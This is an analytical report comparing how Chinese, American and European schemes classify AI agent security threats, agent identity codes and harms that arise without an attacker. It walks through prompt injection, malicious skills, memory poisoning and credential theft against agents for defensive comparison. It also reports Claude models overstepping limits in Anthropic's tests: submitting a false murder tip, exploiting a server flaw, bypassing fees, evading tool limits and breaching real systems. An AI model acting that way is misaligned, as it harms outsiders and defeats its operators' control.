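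A "none" in the table means the document has no name for that step, but its requirements may still protect against it. ETSI has no label for poisoned memory, yet it recommends that System Operators analyse their logs for changes in behaviour. If Maria's agent began contacting an unfamiliar address every night, a good log review could catch it even if nobody knew the instruction was in the agent's memory.

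The Act has no term for the misuse of stored credentials either. But Article 15(5) requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, and a recruitment agent that logged in to other accounts for an attacker would clearly have failed to do so. A provider could meet the requirement by limiting which accounts the agent can reach.

One control can also protect against several threats. Restricting an agent's use of tools while it handles untrusted data is MITRE's listed protection against five techniques, ranging from prompt injection to data destruction. Its protection against hostile skills is to limit the permissions of the agent's tools. ETSI has a similar requirement but doesn't name any threat that it addresses.

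IMDA recommends a more elaborate protection for passwords, in which the agent sends a request with a placeholder and a separate program replaces it with the real password from a secure store. A malicious skill could then search the agent's files without finding the password. It might still cause the agent to make harmful requests through that program, so IMDA also recommends controlling which outside services the agent can contact.

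A document can also label an attack without giving a matching control, as ETSI does with indirect prompt injection. MITRE lists the protections for three of its OpenClaw techniques as "still under investigation", including attacks that change the agent's configuration to turn off its security features. Counting labels would therefore overstate the protection both documents offer.

Labels matter more after an attack. If Maria's IT consultant files the incident only as a supply-chain attack, the obvious response is to delete the skill and change the passwords, but the attacker's instructions could still be in the agent's memory. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026) recommends rebuilding a compromised agent from a known-good version instead of just restarting it, and extending the recovery to memory where relevant. The consultant would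 be more likely to do this if the report also said "memory poisoning".

### How other schemes divide the same attack

ATLAS has a specific technique for each of the five steps: compromise of AI software in the supply chain, prompt injection, credential harvesting, exfiltration through an agent's tools, and poisoning of the agent's context. This supports splitting the attack into these steps, but it is weak evidence that ATLAS is better than the other schemes in general. MITRE investigated OpenClaw and then reported seven new techniques "unique to OpenClaw", so a close fit is unsurprising.

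Academic researchers have mostly tried to explain how the parts of such attacks connect. *OpenClaw in the Wild* (Ma, Han and colleagues, 2026) follows attacks across five trust boundaries, the points where less trusted material reaches a more trusted part of the system. The boundaries cover chat channel access, sessions and stored state, tool execution, outside content, and the supply of extensions. Maria's malicious skill would enter at the extension boundary and then affect the tools and the stored state.

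Ma and colleagues conclude that prompt injection, memory poisoning, tool misuse and malicious skills are stages of one problem, in which untrusted influence reaches more privileged parts of the system. Their account explains why no single OWASP or NIST category fits the attack well, and it shows engineers where a barrier could go. It is less useful for counting incidents, since one attack may cross most of the boundaries between parts of the system.

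Zheng and colleagues review several other schemes for classifying OpenClaw's threats and present their own list of seven risks for ordinary users, drawn from vulnerability databases, research, users' reports and known incidents. One scheme they review sorts threats into cognition, execution and interaction. Another uses five layers that follow the agent's life cycle. Both could cover a malicious skill, but their categories are no easier to match than those of NIST and OWASP, because "execution" describes what the agent is doing and a life-cycle layer describes when.

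Wang and colleagues, a third team in the review, tested their categories on a live copy of OpenClaw. They divided what an attacker can poison into the agent's capabilities, identity and knowledge. Attacks succeeded 24.6% of the time before any poisoning, and between 64% and 74% of the time when the testers poisoned any one of the three. Attacks on capabilities still succeeded 63.8% of the time against the strongest defence the team tried. Each category therefore matters in practice, but the similar success rates do not show that the boundaries between the categories are in the right place.

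Singapore's two agencies separate causes from effects more clearly than OWASP does. IMDA names five concerns about OpenClaw: immature software, weak access control, exposed data, third-party skills and memory poisoning. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore names essentially the same five, then lists what they can lead to, including agent hijacking and tool misuse. Its advisory treats a malicious skill as a cause and the hijacking of Maria's agent as a consequence, while OWASP lists both among its ten risks.

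The schemes also differ in how much detail they keep. The technology company Cisco originally placed prompt injection under goal hijacking and gave jailbreaks a separate category. Cisco's *Evolving With Agentic Risk* announces a second version of its taxonomy that merges the two, because researchers would label the hardest cases differently and inconsistent labels make automatic detectors less reliable. Cisco still records the source of the text, but at a lower level of the taxonomy. NIST separates misuse by the system's own user from attacks by a third party. Cisco's merged category may be easier to apply consistently, but NIST's distinction lets a company see whether banning the user would help.

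OWASP and Cisco both use the term "excessive agency", but they mean different things by it. OWASP uses it for an application that has too much power, and Cisco uses it for an agent that exceeds its authority without an identifiable outside instruction. If a malicious skill tells Maria's agent to raid her accounts, an OWASP analyst could list excessive agency as a contributing weakness because the agent had too much access. A Cisco analyst would call the attack goal hijacking because the instruction came from outside. A crosswalk that matched the two "excessive agency" entries by name would therefore be wrong for this attack.

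Cisco tries to reduce such disagreements with long written specifications that give examples on both sides of each boundary. An AI model applies these specifications to an agent's whole sequence of actions. Anyone publishing a crosswalk between the American, European and Chinese schemes could similarly list two or three borderline attacks beside each match and explain how each was labelled, so that another analyst could check the labels.

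## Identity for agents: voluntary credentials or a national code

When an agent acts for someone, the business it deals with needs to know which agent it is, who authorised it and for what. China has published guidance for a national identity code for agents and plans to make the code mandatory. In the United States, NIST is looking at how to adapt the credentials that companies already use for people and software. The EU's digital identity law covers people and organisations, so an agent would have to rely on its owner's identity.

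### Where a delegated purchase goes wrong

Suppose Maria tells her assistant to buy 500 cardboard boxes for no more than €300. The assistant compares prices and passes the order to a purchasing agent that another company runs. The purchasing agent logs in to Maria's account with a wholesaler, places the order and pays.

The easiest way to set this up is for Maria to give the agent her password. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a 2026 blog post, describes this as common. The wholesaler then can't tell the agent from Maria, or from someone who has stolen her password. Many access tokens have the same weakness because they work for anyone who holds them. Someone can also impersonate the seller, using a fake wholesaler's agent to take the order and the money.

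Maria's password also gives the agent more access than it needs. The agent could change the delivery address, read old invoices or order €10,000 worth of goods on credit. OWASP lists this as ASI03, identity and privilege abuse. NIST warns that excess access is more dangerous with agents, because an agent may try many routes to its goal and use any forgotten password it finds.

The handover between the two agents makes the purchase hard to trace because both use Maria's login, so the wholesaler's records show only that Maria bought boxes. If 5,000 arrive, she may not be able to prove whether her assistant misread the order or the purchasing agent changed it. Approving every step herself would help only as long as she kept reading the requests.

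Better identity checks would not stop every theft. An assistant hijacked by a hidden instruction on a product page still has its genuine credentials, so the wholesaler would see a real agent with real permission. A spending limit would cap the loss, and good records would help Maria find the cause.

### The seven parts of GB/Z 185

China's series, *Artificial Intelligence — Agent Interconnection* (GB/Z 185-2026), is voluntary, as its GB/Z designation indicates. The China Electronics Standardization Institute, TC260's secretariat, organised the drafting with more than 70 companies, according to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the "Era of Collaboration"!* (2026). Officials presented the series on 26 June 2026, but a catalogue entry, *GB/Z 185.2-2026* (2026), dates the part on identity codes to 22 May.

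| Part | Subject | Use in Maria's purchase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | General architecture | Sets out the roles of users, agents, registrars and tools |
| 2 | Identity code | Gives each agent its own code |
| 3 | Identity management | Covers registration, credentials and checks |
| 4 | Agent description | Lets the wholesaler's agent advertise that it sells boxes |
| 5 | Agent discovery | Helps the assistant find that agent |
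| 6 | Agent interaction | Lets agents exchange messages in pairs or groups |
| 7 | Tool invocation | Lets an agent call an outside tool, such as a payment service |

The series almost certainly has seven parts, although some accounts give eight. The ministry describes seven, and SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* lists each by number and title. Ma (马, 2026), in *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布*, reports eight documents but names only seven subjects.

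SESEC calls the technology that the series introduces the Agent Interconnection Protocols (AIP), which are sets of shared rules that programs use to exchange messages. The ministry acknowledges two international alternatives, MCP for connecting agents to tools and A2A for connecting agents to each other, but thinks neither fully meets the industry's needs. The series has aims besides security. According to *AI agents get 'digital ID cards' under China's first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026), state television also said that companies could reuse standard components to cut costs and launch products sooner.

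### How an agent gets a code

An agent's provider applies to an identity registration service. If the agent passes verification, the service opens an account for it, assigns it a unique code and issues credentials. The service can later suspend, reactivate or revoke the identity. Before two agents work together, they must authenticate each other, and the result helps determine what each may access.

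Like a car's number plate, the code identifies an agent but is easy to copy. The credential, which might be a digital certificate linked to a secret key, proves that the code belongs to the agent presenting it. An agent that presented a stolen code without the key would fail the check.

*Agent Collaboration Protocols Architecture for Internet of Agents* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from four researchers at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, gives a better idea of what a code could contain. The code could identify the registration centre, the agent's provider, the agent and the specific copy that is running. A verification service would confirm that the agent's credential was genuine, current and not suspended. The design resembles GB/Z 185, with five similar groups of functions and the same three modes of interaction. However, it is a working draft for an internet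 standards body and may differ in detail from the Chinese series.

If the purchasing agent had such a code, the wholesaler could check that it was genuine and find out which company to contact if something went wrong. That would make impersonation harder and the order easier to trace, but it would do less to prevent excess privilege. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology says that permission checks apply throughout the process, but the wholesaler couldn't learn from a valid code alone that Maria's limit was €300. The agent would also have to carry a trustworthy record of her instruction.

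More than 50 companies were testing the series by late June, according to Yan Cui's *智能体互联"国标"发布 将统一身份认证、全程追溯* (严, 2026). In July, CCTV News reported in *给"AI"发身份证！* (央视新闻, 2026) that the first batch of codes covered more than 2,000 agents in key industries. These figures show that the registration system works at a small scale, but not whether it reduces fraud.

### The plan to make codes mandatory

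At the June launch, Zhu Meina, a deputy director at China's market regulator, said the government would make the identity-code standards mandatory at a suitable time. She said officials had started with guidance to accommodate competing technologies and leave room for trial and error. Before then, they will recruit companies to test the standards and wait for enough feedback, according to SESEC. Standards on auditing agents and on trade between them will follow, and could be voluntary or mandatory.

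Officials gave no date for the conversion. On 27 June, the day after the launch, the Standardization Administration issued a list of 29 planned mandatory standards (国家标准委 (2026)). The list includes the general security standard for agent applications, which is due within 18 months, but nothing on identity codes. The security standard could still refer to the codes, which would make at least part of the system binding sooner.

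SESEC warns European companies that all agents operating in China "may soon need a unique identifier". The government clearly intends something like this, but SESEC is guessing about the timing.

### The American approach

The National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), a part of NIST, builds example security systems from commercial products. In the center's February 2026 concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues propose applying existing standards to agents instead of creating a new identity system. The paper lists ideas and questions, and nobody has to follow it.

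One of the standards they are considering is OAuth, which lets someone give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. Maria would log in to the wholesaler's site herself and approve a request from her assistant. The wholesaler would then issue the assistant a token to show each time it used the account.

NIST describes several additions to OAuth that would suit agents. Rich Authorization Requests can limit a permission to, for example, one order of boxes for up to €300. Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession ties a token to a secret key, so a thief would need the key as well as the token. Developers are working on Transaction Tokens, which would carry the terms of Maria's permission from her assistant to the purchasing agent and help prevent the purchasing agent from gaining more authority than the assistant has.

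The NCCoE's list also includes SPIFFE, which gives a running program a cryptographic identity, and OpenID Connect, which lets a service verify who the user is. SCIM, also on the list, helps a company create and cancel identities across its systems, which would be useful when the company retires an agent.

Booth and colleagues leave open whether an agent's identity should be permanent or end with its task, and how to set the least privilege an agent needs when its actions are hard to predict. They also want to track where prompts and data came from, so that a system can take this into account before letting an agent act. That could help against hijacking, which a valid identity does not prevent. If the assistant's order depended on text from an unknown website, for example, the system could ask Maria to confirm it.

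A more serious limitation of the project is that Booth and colleagues concentrate on agents inside companies and, at least at first, leave out external agents from untrusted sources. The wholesaler is dealing with an external agent. NIST acknowledges that consumer agents are the harder case, because a business has little control over a customer's agent and may mistake it for a person. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login methods, is in the early stages of exploring credentials that link an agent to its user.

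The NCCoE received more than 600 formal responses to the paper, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), a listing for a conference talk on 10 November. Some respondents have a commercial interest, such as SpruceID, which builds digital identity software and submitted *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026). The centre has since released a summary of the comments and now takes feedback on a rolling basis, according to its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The listing, written before the talk, describes the centre's demonstration project as planned.

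NIST has produced less than China, which had already issued identity codes by July. But American companies don't have to wait for NIST, because OAuth and SPIFFE are already in use.

### What European law offers

The EU's digital identity law, known as eIDAS, dates from 2014. A 2024 amendment requires each member state to offer a digital identity wallet, usually a phone app, which people can use to prove who they are or share a single fact, such as their age. The law's definition of electronic identification covers people, organisations and people who represent others, but not AI agents.

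Maria could use a wallet to prove that she represents her shop. She might also sign a statement that a particular assistant may spend €300 on boxes, which the assistant could show to the wholesaler. Unlike a code alone, this would link the agent to a person and a specific permission. But eIDAS does not set out a standard permission of this kind for agents, so the wholesaler's software might not recognise it.

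EU rules require the customer's approval for most online payments to be tied to a specific amount and payee, so a hijacker could not simply reuse Maria's approval to pay someone else. Exceptions include small payments and payees the customer has marked as trusted. The rules also don't give the bank a way to identify the agent that prepared the payment.

The AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are dealing directly with an AI system, unless this is obvious, but not to say whose agent it is. The EU database of high-risk systems will describe each product, not each customer's copy of it. ETSI's provision on permissions is more useful for limiting access, but organisations can choose the method.

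### What each design protects and what it costs

The table compares the designs as they would apply to Maria's purchase. The assessments are the author's own.

| | Chinese identity code | Credentials NIST is considering | EU identity wallet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation | Strong protection if sellers check credentials | Strong inside a company, weaker between strangers | Proves who Maria is, but not which agent is acting |
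| Excess privilege | Depends on permissions added to the code | Strong if tokens are narrow and short-lived | Depends on Maria signing a limit |
| Traceability | One code could connect records from many services | Investigators may have to match several companies' logs | Connects an approval to Maria |
| Privacy | A lasting code could reveal an agent's activity across services | Separate tokens are harder to connect | The law restricts tracking of wallet users |
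| State visibility | Potentially high, depending on access to the registry | No central registry of agents | The state may issue the identity, but the law limits monitoring of its use |
| Market access | Could become a condition of operating in China | No registration with NIST | No duty to register agents |

The privacy risk of a code depends on how it is checked. If the wholesaler had to query a central service at each purchase, the service's operator could learn where Maria's assistant shops. The operator would learn much less if the wholesaler could check a certificate on its own computer, though the wholesaler might take longer to discover that a code had been revoked. Liu and colleagues also include a monitoring function that exports agents' logs for auditing and governance, and recommend privacy controls for it. Nothing in the ministry's explanation indicates that the government would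 receive a record of every transaction, but a registry of every agent would make such monitoring easier to add.

### The case for a national code

A national code would help most when two agents have never dealt with each other, a situation that TC260's July draft on agent interaction also covers. The wholesaler cannot negotiate separate security arrangements with every company that makes a shopping agent, but with a national code it could run the same check on all of them. Small sellers would gain the most, since they can't afford to build many different checks.

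A shared registry would also make revocation quicker. If a purchasing agent turned out to be fraudulent, the registrar could suspend its code, and every seller that checked the registry would know. Without the registry, each seller might have to discover the fraud itself. Registration could make it harder for one criminal to pose as hundreds of independent agents, provided registrars verified applicants properly.

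These benefits grow as more agents and sellers take part, which is an argument for making the code mandatory. Under a voluntary system, honest companies might register their agents while the agents sellers worry about most remain unregistered. NIST itself expects people to keep sharing passwords with their agents unless the secure method is also easy.

### The case against

A mandatory code may not identify those agents either. An agent with Maria's password can still log in as Maria without presenting its code. Sellers would have to detect such agents or stop accepting passwords alone, and neither is simple. Attackers can also hijack a registered agent, and a seller who sees a valid code may trust the agent too much.

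One permanent code per agent also works badly for some software. An assistant might start 20 temporary agents to compare prices and delete them a minute later. Registering each one would be slow, but giving them all the same code would make it harder to tell which one made a mistake. Liu and colleagues' separate number for each running copy is one possible solution.

Foreign companies could face considerable costs. A developer might have to register through a Chinese provider, adapt its product to Chinese protocols and maintain a separate version for other markets. The person running a copy of an open-source agent such as OpenClaw might have to register it, so a hobbyist could face the same paperwork as a large company.

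A shared check on agents' identities is possible without a single national registry. *Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026), one developer's experimental draft, proposes a federation of registries that would give agents lasting identities tied to hardware. Several registrars could compete, and no single one would see everything, but sellers would have to decide which registrars to trust.

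The case for a mandatory code is strongest for agents that make payments or sign contracts with strangers, since a code adds little for an agent that only sorts its user's inbox. If China makes the code mandatory, its drafters will have to decide whether both kinds of agent need to register, and whether a foreign agent needs a Chinese code to place a single order with a Chinese shop.

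## Harmful content, social effects and loss of control as security threats

The schemes disagree about which of an agent's harms are security problems, especially politically or socially harmful output, effects on jobs and social order, and harm that an agent does without an attacker. TC260's general framework covers all three. Most American and European security documents leave out content and social effects, which other laws partly cover. The differences are much smaller between documents with the same purpose, but the Chinese ones still emphasize political content more.

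The judgements in this table are the author's own.

| Document | Harmful content | Jobs, dependence, social order | Harm without an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| TC260's general framework | Yes | Yes | Yes, as loss of control |
| NIST taxonomy (2025) | Only if someone gets around the model's restrictions | No | No |
| CAISI's questions (January 2026) | No | No | Yes, if it threatens confidentiality, integrity or availability |
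| OWASP's model and agent lists | Misinformation | Only misplaced trust in an agent | Yes, as rogue agents |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | No | No | Partly: systems must withstand failures |
| AI Act, Article 15(5) | No | No | No, but Article 15(4) covers errors and faults |

### Politically and socially harmful output

If a chatbot falsely accuses a shop of selling stolen goods, China's GB/T 45654 classifies the answer as defamation, and OWASP could call it misinformation. If a chatbot for the Chinese public called for Taiwan's independence, the Chinese standard would classify that as inciting separatism, but no American or European security scheme has a category for such an answer.

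Chinese guidance on agents keeps this concern. The June 2026 guide to assistant-type agents requires defences against prompt injection. Cao and Xiang report that it also requires "ideological security" reviews and human checks when government offices use agents. Its section on content recommends authoritative sources both to reduce hallucinations and to align agents with mainstream values, two aims that an engineer would probably treat separately.

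In the United States, the First Amendment protects most political speech, so the government has little power to make a chatbot's developer suppress it. But the Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and the Federal Trade Commission can use consumer protection law against companies that deceive their customers. The government also influences content as a buyer, through a July 2025 executive order that directs federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral.

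The EU addresses harmful content and its social effects in several laws. The Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to assess risks to elections, public debate, fundamental rights and public security. The AI Act bans systems that use manipulative techniques to cause people significant harm. European lawmakers therefore connect content with security, but they do so in platform law and a list of banned practices rather than in the AI Act's article on cybersecurity.

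### Jobs, dependence and social order

TC260 has changed its wording on jobs. In 2024 it warned that AI was "transforming traditional views on employment, fertility, and education" and challenging the traditional social order, a passage that Sheehan and Singer call brief and ambiguous. Version 2.0 uses economic terms, saying that "the value of labor as a production factor is diminished" and that demand for traditional labour falls as a result. It also warns that relying on AI could erode people's ability to learn, research and create independently, and that some people may become emotionally dependent on human-like systems.

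These harms can occur without an attacker, and no software patch would fix them. They fit more easily under "security" in China because official doctrine since 2014 has counted political, economic, cultural and social security as parts of national security. Weng Chunlu, a doctoral student of national security policy at the Central Party School, takes a similarly broad view in *从二阶防控到四阶规避* (翁, 2025). Weng uses the Chernobyl disaster as a metaphor for a major AI accident and wants policy to stop harms such as energy consumption, "ethical debt" and the breakdown of society from passing between generations. The paper is not government policy, but it shows how broadly the Chinese term can be used.

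American and European bodies break the subject into smaller problems. NIST's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024), a voluntary companion to its AI Risk Management Framework, lists over-reliance and emotional attachment among the risks of interacting with AI. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into companion chatbots and their effects on children. The AI Act bans systems that exploit people's age, disability or poverty in ways that cause significant harm. It also regulates recruitment software because unfair rejections affect applicants' rights, but leaves the number of jobs to employment and welfare policy.

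China may also be moving towards more specific rules on dependence. The five-year plan that calls for better filing of agents also covers "human-like interactive services", according to Zhao Jingwu.

### Claude's unintended actions on real websites

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a Philadelphia police site. Claude filled in a form there, falsely indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The tip was marked as spam in the site's records and never reached investigators. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026).

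Two days later, Anthropic described four kinds of unintended action in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026):

- Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted sensitive forms on real websites when it should not have.
- It got around a token or fee that restricted access to data.
- It used link-shortening services to get around limits in its own tool for fetching web pages.

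Anthropic attributes most of these actions to what it calls "persistence", in which Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping". The company says the real-world impact was minimal, but it turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that new monitoring tools reliably catch such behaviour.

The report shows that these incidents happen, but not how often. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) points out that Anthropic investigated its own products and did not publish the number of incidents, the number of transcripts it reviewed or the share of runs affected. The new tools blocked every case in the report, but that is an easy test because Anthropic already knew about those cases.

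### Where each scheme would put the case

OWASP's agent list has the closest label, "rogue agents", which covers a misaligned agent that departs from its purpose. The main example in that entry also had no attacker. NIST's 2025 taxonomy has no code for any of the four kinds because it sorts attacks by the attacker's goal.

CAISI's January request for information covers uncompromised models that threaten confidentiality, integrity or availability. Getting restricted data without permission arguably threatens confidentiality. A false tip threatens the integrity of police records by making them less reliable.

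The case does not clearly fall under the October guidance on "control incidents" by NIST, NSA and CISA, which covers only significant uninstructed actions that break the operator's limits. Anthropic had told Claude to carry out tasks on web pages, so filling in a form wasn't wholly uninstructed. The fees and tokens were limits set by the website owners, not the operator. Link shortening fits best because Claude was evading a limit in its own tool, but it is probably the least harmful of the four and might not count as significant.

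ETSI has no label for the case, but its rule on permissions would help. An agent that only needs to read web pages should not be able to submit forms. Article 15 of the AI Act separates attacks from malfunctions. Paragraph 4 requires high-risk systems to be resilient against errors and faults, and paragraph 5 covers attempts by outsiders to alter them. Article 14 adds human oversight, including a way to stop the system.

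The EU has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models. Its 2025 code of practice, which helps developers of these models comply with the AI Act, lists loss of control and harmful manipulation among the risks they should assess. The code covers these risks in a chapter called "Safety and Security", so even European documents differ on which risks they group with security.

TC260's 2024 framework described loss of control as a future AI that might copy itself and seize power. China's 2026 documents on agents are closer to the Anthropic case. The May policy requires an agent to stay within what its user has authorised, and the planned mandatory standard is meant to address departures from the user's intent. But these rules focus on the user, while Claude's actions affected outsiders. If a user wanted data without paying for it, Claude's workaround would match the user's intent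 and still harm the agency that charged the fee.

Whether an attacker exists can also depend on whose system one is defending. Rijo reports that the server with the software flaw belonged to a university. To the university, Claude was the attacker. Zhao concludes from such cases that defenders need to rethink protections that look for malicious intent, because agents can launch attacks that no human directs.

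An incident can also have several causes. Between April and July 2026, Claude models gained access to the real systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) calls this a malfunction caused by misconfigured test environments. It is an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor and does not represent the OECD's official views. Anthropic describes Claude's actions as misaligned but narrow in scope. Claude Mythos 5 kept attacking even when researchers edited a transcript to include stronger signs that the systems were real. An investigator who could record only one cause would have to leave out either the faulty setup or the model's behaviour.

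### National priorities, remit or type of document?

The schemes may differ because governments have different priorities, because the bodies have different jobs, or because the documents differ in purpose and date. Comparing TC260's framework with NIST's taxonomy can't separate these explanations, since all of them apply at once. Comparing documents from the same country or body is more informative.

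Information security is one of 12 risks listed in NIST's 2024 profile of generative AI. Others include hateful content, false information, over-reliance and environmental damage. NIST's taxonomy of attacks, published eight months later, leaves out most of these other risks because effects such as losing a job to AI or growing attached to a chatbot are not attacks. Leaving them out is therefore poor evidence that NIST had no interest in social effects.

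In China, the emergency response centre CNCERT helped release version 2.0 of TC260's framework in September 2025, which includes warnings about labour and creativity. Six months later, CNCERT issued an alert on OpenClaw that dealt with permissions, default settings, prompt injection and software flaws. A discussion of the labour market would have been of little use in the alert, which was for people with a risky program on their computers.

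TC260's July 2026 guide to deploying and using agents is also closer in scope to OWASP's agent list than to TC260's own framework. USITO describes the guide's purpose as the secure use of agents, which is close to OWASP's subject, whereas the framework extends to risks such as terrorism and unemployment. The guide is organized by stages of use, while OWASP lists risks. USITO's description is too brief to show whether the guide has any rules on content.

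The June guide by Xinhuanet and CAICT allows a closer comparison. Requirements for five of its seven steps match OWASP's entries well:

| Step | Requirement in the June guide | Closest OWASP entries |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Defend against prompt injection and manipulated images or other media | ASI01, goal hijack |
| Memory | Separate sessions, encrypt stored data and prevent tampering | ASI06, memory poisoning |
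| Tools | Control access through a gateway and give minimum permissions | ASI02, tool misuse; ASI03, privilege abuse |
| Execution | Isolate the agent and have a person review high-risk actions | ASI05, unexpected code execution |
| Collaboration | Verify agents' identities and monitor how groups of them behave | ASI07, insecure communication; ASI08, cascading failures |

The ideological review has no counterpart on OWASP's list. The industry alliance's April guide to OpenClaw-type agents also includes illegal content among its input risks, but none of its nine risk areas concerns jobs or social order. Chinese experts writing for people who run agents thus tend to leave out the wider social effects but often keep content control. Content control is therefore more likely than social effects to reflect a real national difference.

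The four threats behind the planned mandatory standard do not include even harmful content. Yi Xin explains the project by saying that security risks have spread from what models produce to what agents do. China already has rules for chatbot content, so the drafters may see no need to repeat them.

The bodies' different remits partly explain China's emphasis on content. The Cyberspace Administration, which has great influence over TC260, regulates online content as well as cybersecurity. NIST has no power to regulate speech, OWASP works on software security, and CEN and CENELEC are drafting standards around five terms that EU lawmakers chose. But remits also reflect priorities, since the Chinese government chose to give one regulator responsibility for both content and cybersecurity.

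Politics can also change what an American body covers. In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan recommended removing references to misinformation and climate change from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. If a later edition omits them, the reason will be a change in government policy, not in NIST's remit or the document's purpose.

Whether a document treats harm without an attacker as a security threat is more closely related to when it was published than to where. As agents became more capable, bodies in several countries widened their definitions within about a year. OWASP included rogue agents in December 2025, and CAISI asked about uncompromised models a month later. On 30 April 2026 the NSA (2026) released guidance with Australia and others that also covers deceptive behaviour. CyberScoop reports that the agencies admitted the security field had not fully caught up with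 agents. China's policy on agents followed in May. In June the Frontier Model Forum mentioned "compounding errors across a multi-step workflow" alongside attacks, and the American guidance on control incidents came out in October.

### How experts read the priorities

Sheehan and Singer, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, think control over politically sensitive content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules, with privacy, discrimination and effects on workers playing a smaller role. They don't expect these priorities to change, but they see the new attention to open-source models, weapons and loss of control as a real attempt to prepare for large-scale risks. They think the fear of losing control is partly political, because an AI system that escaped human control would also escape the Communist Party's control.

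They also believe TC260 wrote version 2.0 mainly for Chinese readers, because it came out during China's national cybersecurity week, even though the UN General Assembly was only a week away, and because the first version had quickly led to domestic standards. If they are right, the framework is better evidence of what Chinese officials think than a diplomatic statement would be. They still think Beijing gives more weight to developing AI than to its risks.

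Geopolitechs noted in September 2025 that the Cyberspace Administration had been in no hurry to issue more binding AI rules and kept its influence through TC260's yearly updates. The framework might therefore be broad partly because the agency wants to stay involved in every aspect of AI. The mandatory standard for agents came later and suggests that the regulator has become more willing to impose binding rules.

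Chinese experts' own accounts vary with their work. Sheehan and Singer report that Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, considers extreme risks one of the most important additions in version 2.0. CAICT makes a more technical case for a broad view, which doesn't depend on Chinese politics, in *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (中国信息通信研究院, 2026). It argues that AI security differs from ordinary network and data security because risks arise in more places, defences are still experimental, testing is harder and existing management methods don't suit it well.

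Speakers at a Chinese internet security conference focused on attacks and control, according to *筑牢智能体发展安全防线* (赖, 黄, 2026). Zhao Zhiguo, a former chief engineer at the industry ministry, said that agents extend the risk from technical faults to out-of-control decisions. He asked who would be responsible when an agent signed a contract or exceeded its authority. Wu Hequan, of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, warned of groups of agents attacking from many directions at once.

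Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360, wants China to develop its own AI for finding software flaws. His company could profit from that, but it is also a conventional security concern that an American executive might share. The article, originally published in the state-run *Economic Daily*, quotes none of the three on political content. That subject was unlikely to come up at a security conference, so its absence is weak evidence of how much it matters to the government.

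Interpretations of American priorities have also changed quickly. MeriTalk saw CAISI's January request as part of a shift from existential risk to practical security. Nine months later, the government published guidance on agents that break their operators' limits on their own. The distinction between practical and extreme risks may be less useful for agents, because an assistant that ignores a restriction could cause a small loss today and a serious one once it has more power.

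A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* highlights five risks from the guidance, which the NSA helped to release. They are inherited model weaknesses, more ways to attack, cascading failures, excessive privileges and reduced accountability. All five concern how agents work or who is accountable for them, though a law firm advising clients would naturally notice accountability.

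European priorities are easier to see in the AI Act, whose first article sets out the aim of protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. The Act's cybersecurity clause, Article 15(5), can be narrow because the rest of the Act covers other harms. Comparing only that clause with TC260's framework would leave out those wider protections.

### Better evidence than a count of categories

The number of categories depends on how finely an author divides a subject. GB/T 45654 lists nine kinds of discrimination, which its drafters could have put under one heading. If TC260 split prompt injection into ten types, social effects would make up a smaller share of its framework, even with its priorities unchanged. Readers also sometimes disagree on the count. Geopolitechs describes version 1.0 of the framework as having three families of risk, while TC260's own text has two.

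A count also gives an afterthought the same weight as an urgent problem, and it misses whatever a government handles in another document.

Binding rules are stronger evidence of a government's priorities than voluntary frameworks, because companies have to comply, officials have to check, and some products may never reach the market. By this measure, content control is a real priority in China. Sheehan and Singer note that standards on labelling AI-generated content went from a draft plan to taking effect within nine months in 2025. TC260's warnings about jobs, by contrast, are part of a voluntary framework.

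The EU's ban on manipulative AI has applied since February 2025, while its duty to protect high-risk systems against the five threats in Article 15(5) begins in December 2027. A ban can start before anyone has written a technical standard, whereas companies need time to build and test defences, so the earlier date doesn't prove that European lawmakers worry more about manipulation than hacking.

The United States has no federal law that imposes comparable duties on AI developers in general. However, California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report certain incidents to the state, including a loss of control that causes death or injury. NIST's 2025 taxonomy does not cover loss of control.

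Fines, refused registrations and product recalls reveal more than the text of a law about which rules officials are willing to spend time on, but enforcement records overrepresent violations that are easy to find. Software can spot a banned slogan in seconds, while Anthropic found most of its cases only through a review of transcripts that began in July. A regulator with a hundred content cases and none about loss of control may have found only the violations that were easiest to detect.

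Spending would be another good test, but the available totals are too broad. The market research firm IDC expects China's cybersecurity market to exceed 80 billion yuan (about $11 billion) in 2026, according to the *Economic Daily* article, a figure that covers protection for every kind of computer system. A useful comparison would need separate figures for the staff and test budgets devoted to content, hijacking and loss of control.

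The draft of China's mandatory agent standard should show more clearly whether content control has become part of the binding security requirements for agents. It will have if laboratories must ask agents political questions as well as try to hijack them. If they test only for the four threats named in July, the standard will be much closer to OWASP's list than to TC260's framework.

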